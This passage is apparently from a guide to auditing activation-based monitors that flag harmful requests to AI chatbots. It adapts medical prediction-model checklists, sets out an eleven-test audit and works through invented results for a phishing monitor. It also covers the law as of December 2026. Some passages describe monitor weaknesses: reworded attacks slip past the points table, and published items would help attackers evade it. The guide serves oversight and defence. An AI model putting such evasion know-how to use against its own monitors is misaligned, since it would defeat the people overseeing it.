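| 5–6 Data, participants | Change | Whether a case is a message, a conversation or a user, and which filters acted before the monitor |
| 7 Data preparation | Applies | Chat format, length limits, removal of duplicates and pooling over tokens |
| 8 Outcome | Applies | The version of the policy, who labelled the cases and whether they could see the score |
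| 9 Predictors | Change | The feature, cut-off, written definition and test results for each item |
| 10–11 Sample size, missing data | Applies | The number of independent cases, and requests that the monitor failed to process |
| 12 Analysis | Applies | Every fitting step, including the shortlist, and differences between languages or products in place of hospitals |
| 13 Class imbalance | Applies | The share of harmful training examples and the correction for live traffic |
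| 14 Fairness | Applies | Any steps taken to even out errors between groups |
| 15–16 Output, differences between datasets | Applies | The threshold, how ties count, and how the test data differ from the training data |
| 17 Ethical approval | Change | Who gave permission to read users' conversations |
| 18 Open science | Change | Funding, conflicts of interest and protocol in public, data and code possibly to the auditor only |
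| 19 Public involvement | Change | Whether users had a say, including people the monitor wrongly flagged |
| 20–21 Cases in each analysis | Applies | Numbers of harmful and harmless cases |
| 22 Full model | Change | The encoder's weights as well as the points, since nobody can score a new request from the points alone |
| 23–24 Performance, updating | Applies | Results by language and group, with confidence intervals, and again after every update |
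| 25–27 Interpretation, limitations, use | Applies | What to do with cut-off or unreadable input, and what skills reviewers need |

The list was written for predictors such as age and blood pressure, and for patients who aren't trying to lower their scores. A monitor's report needs these additions:

- the exact versions of the monitored model and the dictionary, and the layer that the dictionary reads
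- the random seeds, with results from at least one other seed
- how many rival monitors the company considered, the margin it used and the rule by which it chose
- what attackers can know, how often they can try and whether they find out when a message raises an alarm

Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. A company can report every item honestly and still have a poor monitor. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a way to score reports against the checklist, but a high score would likewise mean only that the report is complete.

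### Judging bias with PROBAST+AI

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging quality, 16 about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation. It compares development to manufacturing a drug, which happens once, and evaluation to drug trials, which can happen many times. A careful evaluation can give trustworthy figures even for a badly built model, and building a model well doesn't prevent a careless evaluation from giving misleading ones.

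Eleven questions appear in both parts.

| Shared questions | Use for a monitor |
|---|---|
| 1.1–1.3 Suitable sources, suitable design, representative cases | Apply. A benchmark that is half harmful does not represent live traffic |
| 2.1–2.2 Same definition and processing of predictors for everyone | Apply. Every text needs the same chat format, numerical precision and pooling |
| 2.3 Predictors assessed without knowledge of the outcome | Change. The encoder never sees the outcome, but people may have adjusted a feature's label after seeing which cases it caught |
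| 2.4 Predictors available when the model is needed | Applies. A monitor that reads the finished reply can't stop it from starting |
| 3.1–3.2 Outcome defined well and in the same way for everyone | Apply. Flagged and unflagged cases need the same policy and the same labellers |
| 3.3 Outcome assessed without knowledge of the predictors | Applies, and fails whenever reviewers see the alarm before they judge the request |
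| 3.4 Suitable time between predictors and outcome | Applies only to monitors that predict what a model or agent will do later |

The remaining questions concern the analysis.

| Analysis questions | Use for a monitor |
|---|---|
| Development 4.1–4.3: sample size, handling of predictors, missing data | Apply. On/off cut-offs count as handling |
| Development 4.4: recalibration after correcting for class imbalance | Applies to almost every monitor, because builders add harmful examples |
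| Development 4.5: overfitting | Applies with more force, since the builder picks from thousands of features |
| Evaluation 4.1–4.3: more than training data, sample size, missing data | Apply |
| Evaluation 4.4: test data without correction for imbalance | Applies, and a balanced benchmark fails |
| Evaluation 4.5: no leakage from training to test data | Applies. Near-copies of one template count as leakage |
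| Evaluation 4.6: resampling that repeats every development step | Applies. The shortlist is one of the steps |
| Evaluation 4.7: suitable measures of performance | Change. Add detection at the fixed threshold, counted per conversation |

None of the 34 questions covers deliberate evasion, rival models or a predictor that doesn't match its name, so an auditor has to add questions about these.

Assessors answer each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information, then rate each group of questions as a low, high or unclear concern. A group with a single "no" need not be rated high. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* applied these questions to models that read people's posts, which makes them similar to monitors. It rated at least five studies at high risk of bias, and the choice of participants or data was a problem in all five.

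*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older version of the instrument. Many of the studies it covered had left out details that the new version asks about, so ratings from the new version would mostly have measured poor reporting rather than demonstrated bias. An auditor is in a stronger position than a reviewer of published papers, because an auditor can ask the company for missing details. If the company doesn't supply them by an agreed date, "no information" should count as a failure.

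### The audit in order

Before testing anything, the auditor needs to know exactly what the company claims. Gao proposes that every claim about an activation monitor specify eight things:

- the target that the monitor predicts
- the information available to a rival that doesn't read activations
- what counts as the same case, so that copies can't end up in both training and test data
- when the monitor reads the activations
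- the unit on which an alarm counts, such as a request or a whole conversation
- the rival monitor used for comparison
- the data and rule that set the threshold
- the costs, including review time

Gao then distinguishes three levels of claim. The weakest is that the activations contain usable information, which good ranking on new cases can establish. A stronger claim is that they improve on a competitive monitor that sees only the visible text at the same moment. The strongest is that the alarm works, which requires a fixed threshold, a measured false-alarm rate, enough harmful cases and evidence that the threshold still holds on new traffic. None of the four test settings supported the strongest claim, and two supported only the weakest.

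Gao's comparison with visible text also helps prevent exaggerated claims about probes. A model computes its activations from its input, so a monitor given the entire input could in principle do at least as well as one given the activations. A probe may still do better in practice, but that is not evidence that it has access to a user's hidden intentions.

The limits below are examples for the phishing monitor. A bioweapons monitor would need stricter ones, and the auditor and the company should agree on them before the first test.

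| Test | Evidence to request | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Version numbers, cut-offs, points, threshold, and 1,000 saved texts with their totals | The running monitor gives the recorded total on at least 998 texts |
| 2. Claim | Gao's eight fields, with dates | The company filled in all eight before it opened the test data |
| 3. Data | Sources, labelling policy and duplicate check | The test set has no near-copies of training texts, and labellers who can't see scores reach a kappa of 0.6 |
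| 4. Items | Dictionary, activations and written definitions | Each item is active on at least 80% of every listed kind of text with the concept, and on at most 25% of lookalikes |
| 5. Threshold | Random live requests and fresh phishing requests | With 95% confidence, false positives are below 0.5% and detection is above 70% |
| 6. Groups | The same results by language and type of user | No group's detection is more than 10 points below average, and no group has twice the average false-positive rate |
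| 7. Probabilities | Labelled live requests at each total | Predicted and observed counts differ by less than half, or the monitor shows no percentages |
| 8. Comparison | A dense probe and a word-count classifier, tested on the same requests | The table beats the word count and catches at most 10 points less than the probe |
| 9. Rivals | Stored candidates and the written selection rule | The rule picks the installed monitor again, and rivals dispute under 0.5% of live requests |
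| 10. Attackers | Permission to attack the system, and its logs | The whole defence catches at least 75% of reworded attacks |
| 11. Changes | Log of updates to the monitor and the model | Every update has a dated retest |

The identity test comes first, and a failure stops the audit, because the other results are worthless if the company runs a different monitor from the one it submitted.

### The phishing monitor's audit

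Suppose the company flags totals of 6 or more and blocks those requests. It also runs a dense probe on all traffic, which sends other suspicious requests to reviewers. Here are the auditor's invented results:

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | 1,000 of 1,000 totals match | Pass |
| 2. Claim | Eight fields, dated before the test | Pass |
| 3. Data | No near-copies, kappa of 0.71 | Pass |
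| 4. Items | Login item active on 84 of 200 requests for one-time codes (42%) | **Fail** |
| 5. Threshold | 400 false alarms in 100,000 live requests (0.40%), 390 of 500 phishing requests caught (78%) | Pass |
| 6. Groups | Worst results in French, with 72% caught and 0.6% false positives | Pass |
| 7. Probabilities | Reviewers see totals only | Not applicable |
| 8. Comparison | At the same false-positive rate, word count 61%, table 78%, dense probe 86% | Pass |
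| 9. Rivals | Rule picks the same table, 0.3% of live requests disputed | Pass |
| 10. Attackers | Table catches 31 of 100 reworded attacks, table and probe together 84 | Pass |
| 11. Changes | Two updates, both retested | Pass |

The builder's check had already shown signs of the problem with one-time codes, but it used only 20 such requests. A sample of 200 makes it almost certain that the true rate is below 50%.

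The monitor still passed the threshold test because only 50 of the 500 phishing requests asked for a code. It caught 20 of those 50 and 370 of the other 450. An auditor who could see only the alarms could have noticed this difference by sorting the requests by type, but couldn't have known whether the feature, the threshold or a software fault caused it.

The auditor allows the company to keep the monitor running, because switching it off would let through the phishing it catches. But the company may not claim that the monitor covers one-time codes, and it must send every request that mentions such a code to a second classifier until it fixes the item.

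The builder finds another feature that is active on most of the missed requests, and counts the login item as present if either feature is active. The item is now present in 178 of 200 new requests for codes (89%). The change also raises the number of false alarms, to 460 in a fresh sample of 100,000. The 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is just under the limit of 0.5%. The item passes, but the auditor has to repeat every other test that the new feature could affect, including the ones for groups, rivals and attackers.

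### Deciding which verdicts people should check

Between audits, reviewers can read only some of the monitor's verdicts. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a way to choose them using several near-equal models. For a case $x$, they calculate

$$c(x) = \Big|\bar f(x) - \tfrac12\Big| - \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\big|f_k(x) - f_k(v_j)\big|$$

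Here $f_k(x)$ is the probability from model $k$, $\bar f(x)$ is the average over all $M$ models, and $v_1$ to $v_S$ are slightly altered copies of the case. The score is high when the average is far from 50% and small alterations barely change the predictions. If ten models give an average of 62% and the alterations shift their predictions by 5 percentage points on average, the score is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. Cases that score below a chosen cut-off go to a person.

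Banerjee and colleagues measure two kinds of failure. Audit cost is the share of correct verdicts that reviewers read, and audit risk is the share of wrong verdicts that nobody reads. They trained 100 language models to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With one model, about 40% of the mistakes went unread. This fell to 25% with three models and 15% with all 100, and about ten models did nearly as well as all 100.

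The reviewers' workload was heavy. The cut-off allowed the share of cases reviewed to exceed the models' error rate by up to 15 percentage points, which for this task means reviewing nearly a third of all cases. No company could have people read a third of a million requests a day. It could apply the method only to flagged requests, but that would find false alarms and no missed attacks.

The formula would also need to change for a points table. The 50% should become the probability at which the monitor flags, and a small alteration either leaves an item's points unchanged or adds or removes all of them. A high score does not prove that a verdict is correct.

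### Is a flagged user owed a reason?

Gomez and colleagues base their argument on behalf of users on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties. It allows restrictions on speech only if they are necessary and provided for by law. Gomez and colleagues argue that moderation must therefore follow rules that people can understand and challenge. A random seed is not such a rule, and it affects some topics more than others. Retraining with other seeds changed the verdict on 38% of statements about race and 20% of misogynistic or misandrist ones. The treaty binds states rather than companies, as they acknowledge, so for a private service this is mainly a moral argument.

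A company could reply that the reason it gives is true, because this table did block the request based on the login and urgency items. What another table would have done is irrelevant, just as a court's reasons remain valid even if another judge would have given different ones. Detailed reasons also help attackers reword their messages.

A list of active features differs from a judge's reasons because it only describes how the monitor reached its score, whereas a judge's reasons are meant to justify the verdict. The better solution is to separate the alarm from the decision. If a flag leads to a serious penalty, such as losing an account, a person should read the conversation and decide under the written policy. The user then gets that person's reason, for example that the message posed as a bank and asked a customer for a password. This reason doesn't depend on which of 180 tables raised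 the alarm, and the user can dispute it by pointing to the text. If a flag only sends a request to another classifier, a general notice that the service uses automated checks seems enough.

### Must the developer justify its choice of monitor?

If several monitors perform equally well, the company can't defend its choice by pointing to accuracy. Frohnapfel and colleagues cite researchers who think the choice then needs more justification, especially to people whom another model would have treated better. Other researchers, writing about US discrimination law, suggest that companies should search for equally accurate models that disadvantage fewer people.

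However, nobody can examine every near-equal monitor. What counts as near-equal also depends on the type of model and the margin, both of which the company chose. And a company that has to justify choosing one table over 180 others may invent a reason afterwards.

Requiring the company to justify its selection rule is more practical. The company writes the rule down before it sees the candidates' results, for example "the table with the smallest gap in detection between languages, then the fewest items". It stores every candidate, and the auditor reruns the rule to check that it picks the installed monitor. If candidates are still tied, choosing one at random is fair as long as the company records the draw. This procedure makes a self-serving choice harder, though it doesn't prove that no better monitor exists.

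### How much of the feature list to publish

The main advantage of a points table is that people can read it, but nobody outside the company can if it is secret. If the company publishes it, outside researchers can find faults that the builder missed, and users can see whether the monitor penalises something harmless. Secrecy may give little protection, since attackers can learn a lot by sending many messages and seeing which ones the service blocks.

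Each line of a short scoring table reveals more about the monitor than a single weight in a dense probe. Items with negative points are especially sensitive because they show what kind of context makes a request look harmless. Publishing a score is much safer in medicine, since a patient rarely gains anything by faking a lower risk of stroke.

An auditor can measure the danger of publishing the table by giving it to one team of testers and giving another team only the public description. If both teams get about the same number of attacks past the monitor, secrecy adds little protection and the company should publish the table. If the team with the table does much better, the company has reason to withhold it, but should also worry, because employees can leak a table and attackers can reconstruct one.

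When the danger is real, the company can still publish which harms the monitor covers, its error rates by language and group, what happens after an alarm, how to appeal and who audited it. The company gives the exact items, points and cut-offs to the auditor. This is compatible with TRIPOD+AI, whose item on the full model allows restricted access if the developer states the restrictions.

### What the law requires as of December 2026

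No law discussed here sets an accuracy standard for activation monitors, but several could cover them indirectly.

The EU's AI Act has its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and medical devices. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that Articles 11, 13 and 15 and Annex IV require providers of these systems to report performance for specific individuals. They also argue that their conflict ratio would be a suitable measure. But the Act's wording is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that results for groups are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues also accept that their advice to organisations that use these systems goes beyond what the Act requires.

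A phishing monitor on a general chatbot is probably not high-risk under the Act. A monitor built into a hiring assistant would probably be covered by that system's documentation. The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a monitor can help them do so. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Companies should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies.

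California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe how they use outside parties to assess their safeguards, and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't require an outside audit, but it forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks, so publishing an invented detection rate for a bioweapons monitor could be illegal. New York's RAISE Act has similar reporting duties and is due to take effect in January 2027.

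Congress has not passed a comparable law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would require independent audits, incident reports and published descriptions of models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has since been revised, and there are two stronger alternatives, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three bills regulate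 models and their developers, so a monitor would probably matter only as one of the safeguards an evaluator examines.

Outside audits may begin before any of these bills takes effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

Medical-device law offers a model for handling updates. Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could bring. Once the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This law doesn't cover a chatbot's phishing monitor, but an auditor and a company could agree on a similar plan. It might allow a new intercept after a labelled sample, or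 a realignment after quantization if every item still matches on the saved texts. A new dictionary or a sixth item would fall outside the plan and require another audit.
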